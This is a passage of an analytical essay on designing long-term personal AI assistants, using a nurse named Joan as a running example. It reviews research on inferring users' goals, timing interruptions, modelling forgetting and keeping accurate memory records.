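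It also assumes that more data won't always resolve the ambiguity. By Bayes' rule, if people building a family home and people escaping a community are equally likely to look up schools, a search for schools doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, and neither do a thousand more searches. But different goals usually lead to different behaviour in some situation. If Joan's hospital offers her a rise that would make her present town affordable and she leaves anyway, she probably wasn't moving to save money. An assistant that serves her for decades could resolve many ambiguities that Tempo couldn't resolve in a week, though perhaps long after she needed the help.

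All this supports asking Joan what she is trying to do, but giving her the final say also depends on people having authority over their own aims. That could mean that Joan knows her aims better than anyone else, or that she is entitled to decide which aims her assistant serves, even if she is wrong about herself. Sapkota and colleagues seem to rely mainly on the entitlement, since they want people to control how a system that acts for them represents them.

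Self-deception is a problem for the idea that Joan knows best. Suppose she says she is trying to spend more time with her son, but volunteers for every weekend shift. She may be avoiding home without admitting it, and Leont'ev thought people could have motives hidden from themselves. But she may also need the money, or be failing at something she wants. The assistant can't tell which from her rota, so it has no good grounds for overruling her. It should help with the aim she states and keep a record of the weekends she works. Tempo's instructions give a user's notes more weight than their behaviour, which is sensible when choosing what to help with but not when predicting what Joan will do next Saturday.

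Some people can't yet put their goals into words, which favours co-creation over a questionnaire. Leont'ev, following Hegel, believed that people work out their goals partly by acting. He complained that psychologists usually miss this because they give their subjects a ready-made goal. One Tempo participant recognised strivings that had been too far in the background to think or talk about. Another could tell that a striving was wrong but not what should replace it, and wanted several alternatives to choose from. But someone who can't state a goal is also badly placed to check one that a machine proposes.

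The proposal may also change the person who reads it. If Joan reads that she is devoted to keeping her family together, she may agree because it is true or because it is flattering, and she may start to behave that way because she has read it. One participant said that Tempo, working without the user's answers, had described them in terms they would never have used but should consider using in future. That could be self-discovery or influence, and the study can't separate the two. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list shifts in users' goals among the possible effects of prolonged chatbot use, and warn that single-session tests miss persuasion that takes place over many sessions.

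As a partial safeguard, the assistant can ask Joan to describe her goals in her own words before it shows her any suggestions, then offer her several and let her reject them all. Her earlier description would at least show what had changed. Without that description, the assistant is still entitled to act on a striving she agrees to, but her agreement is weak evidence that she already had it.

### Dropped or neglected?

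A long break from a goal is weaker evidence that someone has given it up if they have had no time for it. Joan has tried for years to keep up the piano, but at 45 she hasn't played for three months. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.2 that she has given it up. In an ordinary season, a three-month break has a probability of 0.9 if she has given up and 0.3 if she hasn't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that she has given up to 0.43. But if her hospital has been so short of staff that a break had a probability of 0.8 even if she hasn't given up, the probability that she has rises only to 0.22.

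Conflict between strivings makes silence even harder to interpret. In the third study of *Conflict among personal strivings*, undergraduates reported their thoughts and activities at random moments for three weeks. They were less likely to act on strivings that conflicted with others or that they felt ambivalent about, but spent more time thinking about those strivings. A system that saw only their actions could easily conclude that they had lost interest.

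Better evidence comes from what Joan does when she is free to choose. If the hospital hires more staff and she spends her free evenings on something else, she has more likely given up playing the piano. Selling the piano would be stronger evidence, because it would make it hard to start again. Paying the tuner suggests that she means to play again.

Continued activity can also mislead an assistant about a person's goals. Leont'ev noted that an activity can lose its original motive and come to serve a different one. Joan may have stopped caring about singing but still go to choir because she gives a friend a lift.

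People can still care about a goal after achieving it. Buchinger (2023), in *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age*, analysed a German survey of 52,052 adults and found that having children can remain important to people after they have had them, or after it is too late. People without children had better wellbeing if the goal became less important to them in midlife. The data are observational, so caring less about the goal may not have caused this. Still, an assistant could do harm by repeatedly bringing up a goal that someone has given up. It would do better to ask once whether Joan is still pursuing the goal, has paused it, has given it up or now thinks of it differently.

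Tempo has a useful rule that the language model may not drop an existing striving without giving a reason. But the way it protects the user's edits would cause trouble over a lifetime. If Joan corrected a striving at 25, her wording would still bind the system when she was 67 unless she changed it herself. Sapkota and colleagues suggest asking users to revisit old strivings from time to time and alerting them when new behaviour departs from their edits.

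### How fast old evidence should fade

Like the General User Model, Tempo scores its observations by how long they will stay relevant. The step that groups actions into activities receives such a score, and how to use it is apparently left to the model. Sapkota and colleagues don't test whether the scores are right, but psychologists have measured how long people's broad goals last.

Atherton (2020) and three colleagues studied students who entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. The students rated the importance of about two dozen life goals in seven areas, first at around 18 and then repeatedly through college, and 251 of them did so again at around 40. The researchers calculated *rank-order stability*, a correlation that is 1 if the students stay in the same order, from those who care most about a goal to those who care least, and 0 if the first ratings don't help to predict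 the later ones. On average it was 0.63 from 18 to 22, 0.55 from 22 to 40, and 0.49 from 18 to 40. Over the whole period, religious goals were the most stable, at 0.63, and economic goals the least, at 0.36. As its notes age, an assistant should therefore reduce the weight it gives to one saying that Joan wants a high-status career faster than the weight it gives to one saying that she wants to take part in a church.

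These figures don't fit a constant rate of fading. If stability kept falling as it did in the first four years, it would be about 0.08 after 22 years, but it was 0.49. This is partly because students change faster than older adults.

An older rating is also still useful once there is a newer one. If the ratings at 22 had contained everything in the ratings at 18 that helps predict goals at 40, the correlation between 18 and 40 would have been about 0.63 × 0.55, or 0.35. In all seven areas, the actual correlation was higher than this kind of calculation predicts, though only slightly for economic goals. Based on the average figures, the best simple prediction of someone's goals at 40 would give the rating from 18 about 60% as much weight as the rating from 22.

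Strivings may change sooner than broad goals such as having a family or a successful career. Atherton and colleagues, who studied those broad goals, class strivings as closer to daily life. In *Studying the Motivated Agent Through Time*, 145 young adults reported their own goals three times over three years, and 163 midlife adults did so annually over four years. The content of their goals was only modestly to moderately consistent in rank order. Young adults' sense of who they are may be even less stable. *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis* reports stability coefficients of 0.41 to 0.49 over one year for measures such as how firmly people had made commitments. The Berkeley figures look more stable partly because the researchers corrected them for measurement error.

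Strivings also differ with age. Sheldon and Kasser (2001) collected them from 108 adults aged 17 to 82. Older people listed more strivings about contributing to the next generation and coming to terms with their lives, and fewer about identity and intimacy. Since each person took part at only one age, these differences could reflect when people were born as well as their age.

A sensible assistant would reduce the weight of old evidence at different rates for different levels of goal. A search for flats might matter for weeks and a plan to move for months, while a striving to keep the family close could stay in the model for decades. The Berkeley results support only the slowest of these rates, and they describe groups. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in people's goals at 40 unexplained, so it can't show whether Joan has changed, but it can help the assistant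 decide when to ask her again.

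## Attention and the timing of help

Asking Joan whether she still plays the piano uses some of her *attention*, her limited capacity to take in information and work on it. Whatever one task uses is unavailable to the others. In *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task* (2003), Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people with simple verbal reasoning problems while they were carrying out the steps of a puzzle. People performed worse with even these small interruptions than when they worked straight through.

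Joan is working on a chemotherapy dose when an email arrives saying that her son's school is closing at noon. Interrupting her is risky because a slip could harm a patient, but she hasn't noticed that the school is closing. The assistant has to estimate separately how absorbed she is, how much harm an interruption could do, and what she has missed, because each can change without the others. If she were just as absorbed in a crossword, an interruption would do little harm. She could also have the email open and still miss the word "noon". An assistant that tracked only how busy she was would hold the email back, but if it tracked only what she had missed, it would interrupt her over every unread newsletter.

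### When help is worth an interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the standard rule for deciding when to offer help. Its example is LookOut, a program that read the email a person had open in Microsoft Outlook and offered to show their calendar or draft an appointment. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that the person wanted this help.

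There are four possible outcomes, because the person either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Let B be how much better off the person is if they get help they want than if they don't get it. Let C be how much worse off they are if they get help they don't want than if the program leaves them alone. If p is the probability that they want the help, then:

expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × C

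This is positive, and the program should act, when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose Joan is tidying her inbox, and she would lose 4 points from unwanted help and gain 6 from help she wants. Helping is worthwhile if the probability that she wants it is above 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.4. If she is concentrating and the loss rises to 14, this threshold rises to 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. Being in a hurry lowers the threshold, because going without help she wants is worse for her. If the gain rose to 21 while the loss stayed at 14, the threshold would return to 14 ÷ 35, or 0.4.

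LookOut could also ask first. As with Joan's move to Boston, there are then two thresholds, and asking is best between them. If a question takes away 1 point while she tidies her inbox, the thresholds are 17% and 75%. But a question also interrupts her, and if it takes away 5 points when she is concentrating, asking is never the best choice. The assistant should then act above 70% and stay quiet below.

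These numbers still overstate the case for interrupting. Like Horvitz's own example, they count the harm of breaking Joan's concentration only when she doesn't want the help, though help she wants interrupts her too. If she loses 10 points from the interruption either way, help worth 6 points leaves her 4 points worse off, and the assistant should wait however sure it is that she wants the help.

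The alternative to interrupting someone is often telling them later. Joan will almost certainly want to know about the school, so the assistant has to choose between telling her now and telling her when she has finished the dose. The benefit of interrupting is therefore only what she gains by hearing ten minutes sooner. At ten in the morning she gains almost nothing, but at a quarter to twelve the gain may be worth an interruption.

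LookOut used a simple version of this. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when messages were longer, up to a limit, so LookOut timed its offers by message length. It was also designed to make mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick.

### Estimating the cost of an interruption

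The rule is only as good as the numbers in it, and Joan isn't going to price every interruption. In the early 2000s, researchers at Microsoft tried to estimate the cost automatically. They listed the states a person might be in, such as concentrating alone, talking to a colleague or driving, and asked how much the person would pay to avoid an interruption in each. Software then estimated the probability of each state and calculated an average:

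expected cost = the sum of P(state | evidence) × cost in that state

If Joan would pay a dollar to avoid an alert when she is busy and nothing when she is free, and the software estimates a 70% chance that she is busy, the expected cost of an alert is 70 cents.

For *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible filmed people working in their offices while software logged their typing, applications, calendar meetings, nearby conversation, and whether they were facing the screen. The participants then watched the video and rated the cost of interruption in each period as high, medium or low. Five hours of one person's work produced 9,384 two-second cases, which the researchers used to train and test a model. The model also predicted how long it would be until the person was interruptible for at least five minutes, which an assistant needs to know if it is going to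 wait.

The test was easier than it looks, and much easier than predicting next week's interruptions would be. The researchers trained the model on a random 85% of the cases and tested it on the rest. But the person's state changed only 202 times, or about once every 90 seconds, so nearly every test case came from within seconds of a training case with the same label.

Labelling video is also too much work for most people. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, in *BusyBody* (2004), replaced it with a small window that occasionally asked whether the user was busy. BusyBody combined the answers with logs of computer activity, the calendar, the time of day, conversation detected by a microphone, and location estimated from wireless signals. After several weeks, its personal models correctly classified 87%, 85%, 71% and 70% of the test cases for four people. The two people with the most training cases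 had the most accurate models, but four people are too few to show that more data was the reason.

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy. A program that always answered "busy" would be right 85% of the time about someone who was busy 85% of the time. Horvitz and colleagues also recorded users as busy if they didn't respond while typing or talking. This is a reasonable guess, but it means users' activity helped determine both the predictions and some of the answers they were checked against.

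BusyBody's labels also measure whether people want messages held back, which may differ from how much an interruption would harm their work. Joan might welcome a chat in the middle of a dull but important check. The assistant also can't learn from any of this what she has failed to notice, which it needs to know to estimate the benefit of interrupting her.

### Experiments with proactive assistants

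Programming is convenient for studying interruptions because software can track the work and test the result. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 65 students to one of three proactive assistants. Each student also used an ordinary chatbot for 20 minutes as a comparison. The three proactive assistants increased the percentage of test cases that the students' code passed by about 12%, 18% and 12%.

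This comparison probably overstates the benefit of taking the initiative, because the proactive assistants had access to the students' code, while the ordinary chatbot had only what students typed into it. Several students preferred the proactive version because it had the context of what they were working on, but a chatbot could have that context too without interrupting.

Students' preferences also didn't match how much each assistant helped them. Between 80% and 90% preferred the two more restrained assistants to the chatbot, but only 47% preferred the persistent one, which some called distracting or annoying. Yet the persistent assistant improved their results almost as much as one of the restrained versions. It waited 5 seconds between suggestions, while the others waited 20. But it also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three and used different instructions, so Chen and colleagues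 can't say how much of the annoyance came from the frequency of suggestions.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a proactive programming assistant disrupted its users. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with versions of a proactive one. The proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of the interventions and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which the student stopped to look, found the intervention unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it.

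The students felt more disrupted than you would expect from the 12%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that waited for requests, 4.6 for the basic proactive version and 3.8 for one that showed on screen what it was doing. They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster with the proactive versions. Help that someone ignores can still take up their attention, since they often have to look at it before deciding to ignore it.

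In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied the question in ordinary work rather than in the laboratory. Fifteen professional developers used a proactive assistant for five days in a programming tool made by JetBrains, which employs two of the researchers. The assistant intervened 229 times. Developers were most receptive just after a *commit*, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They were least receptive after rejecting an edit by the AI, when they dismissed 62% of its further offers. One developer said these felt "like advertisement".

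| When the assistant offered help | Study | Share engaged with |
|---|---|---|
| After a change to several lines of code | Pu and colleagues | 73% |
| After the user ran the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% |
| After a commit | Kuo and colleagues | 52% |
| After an unclear request | Kuo and colleagues | 46% |
| After the user rejected an AI edit | Kuo and colleagues | 31% |

Both studies suggest that the end of a step is a good time to offer help. But the assistant offered different things at different moments, so neither study isolates the effect of timing. A review of finished work may be more useful than another version of something the developer has just refused. Active users in the JetBrains study also fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the steady engagement rates could partly reflect which users remained active.

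Developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to proactive suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for suggestions they had requested. Kuo and colleagues interpret this to mean that well-timed help is easier to understand. But developers may have requested suggestions for their harder problems, and the averages include only suggestions that they accepted or copied.

A pause is a much worse cue for offering help than the end of a step. Pu and colleagues had their assistant offer help after 30 seconds of inactivity, assuming that an idle person has attention to spare. Students said they were usually thinking hard at those moments and preferred to ask for help after failing to solve the problem themselves. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a writer who pauses may be concentrating, stuck or rereading. *Too Long to Watch,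 Too Short to Leave* (2026) suggests that a better time may be while someone is waiting for an AI agent to finish a job.

Helpful content can still be unwelcome at the wrong time. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people playing a game complained about an assistant that commented after every move, though several of them liked its explanations when they asked for them. The right timing also depends on the person. One experienced participant in *Pro²Assist* (2026), a study of step-by-step help with physical tasks, found it useless to wait for instructions on a short, simple step. In group conversations, there may be no moment that suits everyone, since *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports persistent disagreement among participants.

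### Deep Personalization

If people differ this much, an assistant could learn each person's preferences from how they react. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) describes a desktop assistant called Coco that was built to do this. A model on the user's hardware monitors the screen, records what the person is doing and probably wants, and decides whether to offer help. It stores these notes and summarises them using the General User Model's method. A separate agent provides the help. That agent currently benefits from larger models in the cloud, so some of the user's information may still leave the device.

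Coco treats engagement with a suggestion as a sign that it was right to interrupt, and rejection as a sign that it was wrong. With only these signals, it could learn to avoid rejection by never offering anything. So it also looks back for moments when it made no suggestion and the person then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. It uses all of these signals to rewrite its instructions or retrain a small part of the model.

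Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on recordings of computer tasks, with a language model deciding when each of four imaginary users would want help. They scored it by *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of offers that the user wanted with the share of the user's needs that the assistant caught. Without adaptation, three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19, mainly because they rarely offered help. With the better of Coco's two learning methods for each model, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.48.

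With the highest-scoring model, Coco caught 49% of the needs, up from 17%. But it also offered help at 25% of the moments when the user wanted none, up from 5%, an increase that the paper calls slight. About 48% of its offers were welcome. If a welcome offer gained Joan 6 points and an unwelcome one lost her 4, as in the inbox example, such offers would gain her 0.8 points each on average. If she were concentrating and an unwelcome offer lost her 14 points, they would lose her more than 4 points each on average. F1 is the same in both situations, so an assistant with a higher score isn't necessarily more useful.

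The gains also went mostly to users who wanted a lot of help. With the same model and learning method, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for an imaginary user who wanted as much automation as possible. It stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted to learn and preferred help only when stuck. An assistant that interrupts too much does the most harm to people like the second user.

In the second test, ten people used Coco for a week during their normal work. A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer, and a thumbs-down or an unread dismissal as a wrong one. A request for help while Coco was silent counted as a missed need. The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six people received no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six later received some.

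This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the score could rise even if Coco's timing didn't improve. If people asked for less help as the week went on, Coco would appear to miss fewer needs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that people may want help without asking for it, so the study probably undercounts missed needs. Ignored suggestions apparently didn't count at all, although people ignored about a third of interventions in the 2025 programming study.

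The best evidence that Coco learned something about timing is one author's account of a week with it. By the second day, Coco had learned to offer help whenever "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth, it had learned a sensible distinction that few people would think to put in a settings menu, offering help when the author was filling in a TODO but not when the author was scrolling past one.

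### Whose costs count

Coco learns from engagement because it is easy to observe, but a company may also want engagement for its own sake. Siegler argues that unprompted messages are the key to keeping people using the new assistants, since many try one idea and then don't know what else to ask for. He means this as praise, but the same effect gives a company that profits from frequent use a reason to interrupt users more often than they would choose.

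The threshold rule shows how this could happen without anyone intending harm. When Joan is concentrating, her benefit of 6 and cost of 14 give a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the company gains an extra 4 points whenever she opens the app, whether or not she wanted the help, and bears only half of her cost, through the risk that she will cancel. Wanted help is then worth 6 + 4 = 10 to the company and unwanted help loses it 7 − 4 = 3, so its threshold is 3 ÷ 13, or 0.23. An assistant using that threshold would interrupt her in many cases where she would be better off without the help.

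Siegler expects people to turn off a service that contacts them too much. That should prevent the worst excesses, but it works poorly against small harms. Joan may notice that an assistant is annoying without noticing that her dose checks now take longer, and she would find it hard to switch once it had kept notes on her life for ten years. Subscriptions weaken the company's incentive to contact her too much, since extra use raises its computing bill without bringing in an extra fee. A company that depends on renewals still wants her to see the assistant doing something, though.

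A more direct remedy is to let Joan set the threshold. LookOut let users enter their own values for benefits and drawbacks or choose the two thresholds directly. BusyBody let users limit how many questions it asked per hour or silence it for an hour or a day, and its designers proposed a slider to control which messages got through. In the 2024 programming study, several students asked for this sort of control. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study could also describe when help would be relevant, such as when a claim lacked evidence, but they still often ignored the suggestions to avoid losing their flow.

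Such settings protect only the people who use them, so the defaults matter a lot. A limit on interruptions also doesn't ensure that the assistant picks the right ones. If Joan allows three a day and the assistant has used them all on offers and updates by eleven, she won't hear about the school.

Batching avoids some of this by saving messages for a time when Joan is free. Twelve separate alerts at 4 points of disruption each would add up to 48, while a single summary at lunch might add up to 5. But batching also delays messages. That hardly matters for a newsletter, but a late notice that school is closed would leave her son standing outside. So the assistant needs an exception for urgent messages, and a company that wants attention has a reason to define "urgent" broadly. Joan should be able to define it herself, and to see afterwards what the assistant interrupted her for and what it held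 back.

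## What the person forgets and what the assistant keeps

Joan promised a former trainee a reference by Friday, and a month later the assistant still has a note of it. Joan's memory of the promise may have faded without her noticing. The note is wrong if she has since told the trainee by phone to ask someone else. People call both the note and what Joan remembers "memory", but they fail in different ways, so "record" is a better word for the note. The assistant has to estimate what Joan remembers and keep its own record correct.

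### How fast people forget

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by memorising strings of syllables and testing himself later. A simple formula based on that work treats forgetting like radioactive decay:

P(recall) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time since the person last practised something, and h is its *half-life*, the time it takes for the probability of recalling it to fall by half. With a half-life of 4 days, the probability is 0.5 after 4 days, 0.25 after 8 and 0.125 after 12.

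The half-life differs between people and between facts, so a system has to estimate it. *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (Settles and Meeder, 2016) describes a model that does this for the language app Duolingo. Its inputs are the number of times a student has seen a word, got it right and got it wrong, and how hard the word is. The model multiplies each input by a weight learned from data, adds up the results, and raises 2 to the power of the total to get the half-life. Adding 1 to the total therefore doubles the half-life. If practice takes Joan's half-life for a Portuguese word from 4 days to 8, her chance of knowing it after 8 days rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and she can wait longer before practising it again.

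Settles and Meeder tested the model on 12.9 million records of students practising words on Duolingo over two weeks. Its predictions of how often a student would recall a word were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the flashcard method Duolingo was using and 0.175 for predicting the average recall rate of 86% every time. But the model could barely distinguish words a student would recall from words a student would forget. Given one of each, it assigned the recalled word the higher probability only 54% of the time, when random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to noisy data and partly to students recalling most words.

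Duolingo records students practising the same word many times, but an assistant would have much less data because Joan promises this reference only once.

### Remembering to do something later

Joan might remember promising a reference if someone asked her, yet still not think of it on Friday. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time *prospective memory*, and the forgetting curve doesn't measure it. Sometimes an event serves as a cue, as when seeing a colleague reminds Joan to pass on a message. An intention to act at a certain time, such as ringing the dentist at three, has no such cue unless she looks at the clock or an assistant reminds her.

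Early reminder systems relied on the person to set the cue. *CybreMinder* (Dey and Abowd, 2000), for example, let people attach a reminder to a situation, including a time and a place. That doesn't help someone who forgets to set the reminder.

Kamar and Horvitz (2011), in *Jogger*, tried instead to predict what a person would forget. Jogger sent reminders about meetings, and considered three possibilities for each one. The person might have forgotten it completely, forgotten details such as the room, or remembered everything. It then calculated:

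value of a reminder = P(would attend) × [P(forgot meeting) × loss from missing it + P(forgot details) × loss from being late] − cost of interrupting

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Joan has forgotten a meeting, which would lose her 50 points, and a 20% chance that she has forgotten the room, which would make her late and lose her 10. If she would attend with probability 0.9, the reminder is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 50 + 0.2 × 10), or 6.3 points, before counting the interruption. The reminder is therefore worth giving while she tidies her inbox, when an interruption loses her 4 points, but not while she checks a dose, when it loses her 14.

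The probability that Joan would attend matters in the formula because a reminder is worthless if she has decided to skip the meeting, even if she has forgotten it. The same is true of the reference if she has quietly decided not to write it.

Jogger's evidence about forgetting was weak because it came from people's own predictions. Participants labelled meetings by whether they would attend, how much the meeting mattered, and whether they would forget it. Jogger learned from these labels and from details of the meetings such as the day, place and organiser. But people may be poor judges of what they will forget, and anyone who could predict it exactly could set their own reminders.

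### More Than Irrational

An assistant could also infer how forgetful someone is from what they do. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) starts with the example of a person who looks for a misplaced phone in several places where it obviously isn't. This looks irrational to someone who saw them leave it in the kitchen, but makes sense given what they remember. The researchers model people as doing the best they can with faulty memories.

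In the model, a simulated user stores observations in memory, where they can later change. After each change, the user works out again what is probably true from everything still in memory. Forgetting one thing can therefore change how the user interprets everything else. The user then chooses an action by noisy rationality, the rule from inverse planning in which better actions are more likely. The value of each action depends on the user's beliefs, which may be false.

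#### The T-maze

Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a *T-maze*, a standard type of memory test. The user starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and each arm at the top has an object too. The user has to look in the room, remember the object and go to the arm with the matching one. They can see only the squares immediately around them. Choosing the right arm earns up to 1 point, depending on how quickly they get there, and choosing the wrong one earns nothing.

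At each step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. A sighting therefore survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)^n, which is the forgetting curve again. The half-life is about 6.6 steps when θ is 0.1 and 1.4 steps when θ is 0.4.

The researchers trained a separate simulated user for each of eleven values of θ from 0 to 1, and the users learned different strategies. With perfect memory, the user glanced into the room and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, the user stayed to look at the object several times. Repeated looks help because a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three more steps, while there is a 62% chance that at least one of four equally old sightings survives. At θ = 0.7, the user forgot the object on the way and went back to check. With no memory at all, the user skipped the room and picked an arm at random.

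#### Inferring the decay rate

The assistant sees the user's moves but not θ or the contents of the user's memory. It has to infer both together, because forgetting is random and two users with the same θ may remember different things. Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*. A particle is one guess about something hidden, with a weight for how plausible it is. The filter keeps a set of guesses about θ, and for each of these a further set of guesses about what such a user might remember now. Each time the user moves, it does the following:

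1. It updates every imagined memory, adding what the user has just seen and randomly deleting sightings at the rate θ.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe about the object.
3. It calculates how likely a user with that belief would be to make the move that the real user made.
4. It multiplies the weight of each guess by that probability, then rescales the weights.

Suppose the assistant thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and the user then turns back towards the room. If users with a θ of 0.1 turn back at that point 5% of the time and users with a θ of 0.7 do so 45% of the time, the probability that θ is 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45), or 0.9. An exact calculation would have to include every possible history of the user's memory, and there are soon too many to handle, so the filter uses only a fixed number of them.

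After 100 steps, the filter's average estimate of θ was within 0.01 of the true value. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. Some values were hard to tell apart for a while. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with either rate often make the same moves.

All of this evidence comes from simulations that favoured the filter. The model that the filter used to interpret behaviour had also generated that behaviour, and the true θ was always one of the eleven values on the filter's list. The results therefore show that the filter can recover a decay rate if people forget in the way the model assumes, but they don't show that people forget this way.

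#### Doing nothing, reminding or advising

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to help the simulated users. At each step it could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and advice a larger one. The assistant had information on which arm was right but not on how forgetful the user was, so it used the filter to estimate forgetfulness.

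The assistant learned to leave users with a θ of 0.3 or less mostly alone. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders, usually just before the user had to choose an arm, along with some advice. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on advice because the user would forget a reminder almost at once. This policy is sensible, and it is more respectful of people with good memories than reminding everyone of everything. The published results report what help the assistant chose, but not how many more users reached the right arm because of it.

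The researchers also wrote the rules for how users respond to help. The simulated users always believed a reminder and took advice only when unsure. But Joan might ignore a correct reminder because she is annoyed, or follow bad advice because the assistant has usually been right.

This is hard to apply to Joan mainly because the assistant knew what the users wanted. Joan rereads a chemotherapy dose three times because her job requires it. An assistant that assumed she only wanted to finish quickly would conclude that she kept forgetting the number. The model also gives each user a single, fixed decay rate, while Joan may remember doses perfectly and birthdays hardly at all, and her memory may be different at 80 than at 25. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their model of forgetting is probably too simple for realistic users. They also propose the framework as a general one that could include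 other memory models, which seems a fair description of its value.

### How an assistant keeps a record

The simulated assistant never gave a false reminder, but a real one can, because its record may be wrong. Suppose Joan mentions that her mother has moved into a care home in Leeds, so she'll be there most Sundays. The assistant must first *extract* something worth keeping, perhaps that her mother lives in Leeds and Joan visits on Sundays. It then *consolidates* this with its existing records, such as four months of train tickets. When Joan asks it to arrange a lunch, it must *retrieve* the fact that she is away on Sundays, even though she didn't mention Leeds or her mother in her request.

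A year later Joan's mother moves to a home nearby, and the assistant has to *update* the record. When her mother later dies, the assistant must stop suggesting trains and Mother's Day flowers, but it shouldn't *delete* her mother from the record. Most facts that stop being true should stay as history, because Joan may want to know in ten years which home her mother lived in. The assistant should delete only things that were never true or that Joan no longer wants it to have.

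#### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that he was excited about systems that "get to know you over your life", as Gaertner (2026) recounts in *A Durable Synthesis of You*. ChatGPT had started saving notes during conversations in April 2024, mostly when it had a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI now compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful.

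In June 2026, a much improved version of dreaming became the main system. It writes a prose profile of the user, with sections for subjects such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. It also revises the profile as time passes. For example, after a trip it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went there in July 2026.

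OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT could use facts from earlier chats, follow preferences such as being vegetarian, and take account of the passage of time. The Decoder and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* give the company's scores:

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
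| Staying current | not given | 52.2% | 75.1% |

This is rapid progress, but a recall rate of 82.8% is still low for an assistant that acts on its own. If a task depended on three facts and ChatGPT recalled each independently at that rate, it would recall all three only 57% of the time. It also failed a quarter of the tests that depended on the passage of time. OpenAI's post doesn't give the age of the facts in its tests, so we can't tell from the scores how well ChatGPT would recall something Joan said fifteen years ago. The post's three goals also don't include knowing when to leave a memory out. For example, a vegetarian who asks for a steakhouse for her father's birthday doesn't want a list of vegetarian restaurants.

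#### Memora and outdated facts

Most tests of an assistant's record measure whether the assistant can find a fact, but don't penalise it for also using one that is no longer true. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) introduced the Memora benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* to fix this. They invented ten professionals and simulated their conversations with an assistant over a week, a month or three months. In these conversations, the professionals add, change and withdraw facts. The system being tested then has to recall information, reason from several pieces of it, or recommend something.

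Each question comes with a list of current facts that the answer should include and outdated ones that it should leave out. The score is:

score = share of current facts included − λ × share of outdated facts used

λ is the number of outdated facts on the list divided by the total number of facts on it, and the score can't go below zero. Suppose Joan asks for a plan for her Sunday, and the list has three current facts and one outdated one, the visit to her mother in Leeds. A plan that includes all four scores 1 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.75. Ordinary accuracy would give it full marks. Even 0.75 is generous if her mother died in the spring, since the formula can't tell an embarrassing mistake from a cruel one.

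Uddin and colleagues tested four language models, each with and without extra reasoning, and six systems designed to keep long-term records. The best scores out of 100 fell as the conversations covered more time:

| Task | One week | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling | 72 | 44 | 41 |
| Recommending | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| Reasoning | 30 | 14 | 11 |

The systems with long-term records relied more on outdated facts as their records grew. Across the three tasks, which were worth 300 points in total, these facts lowered their scores by an average of 18 points after a week and 30 after three months. For the language models without such records, the loss fell over time from 33 points to 18, but only because older conversations no longer fitted into their input, so they lost current facts along with some outdated ones.

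The researchers also examined 75 wrong answers from the best record-keeping systems. Of 25 bad recommendations, 16 came from a preference the user had since changed. One system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. But all 25 reasoning errors, and 18 of the 25 recall errors, involved failing to retrieve everything relevant. An assistant needs to mark old facts as old and still be able to find them, because deleting them would reduce outdated recommendations but increase reasoning and recall errors.

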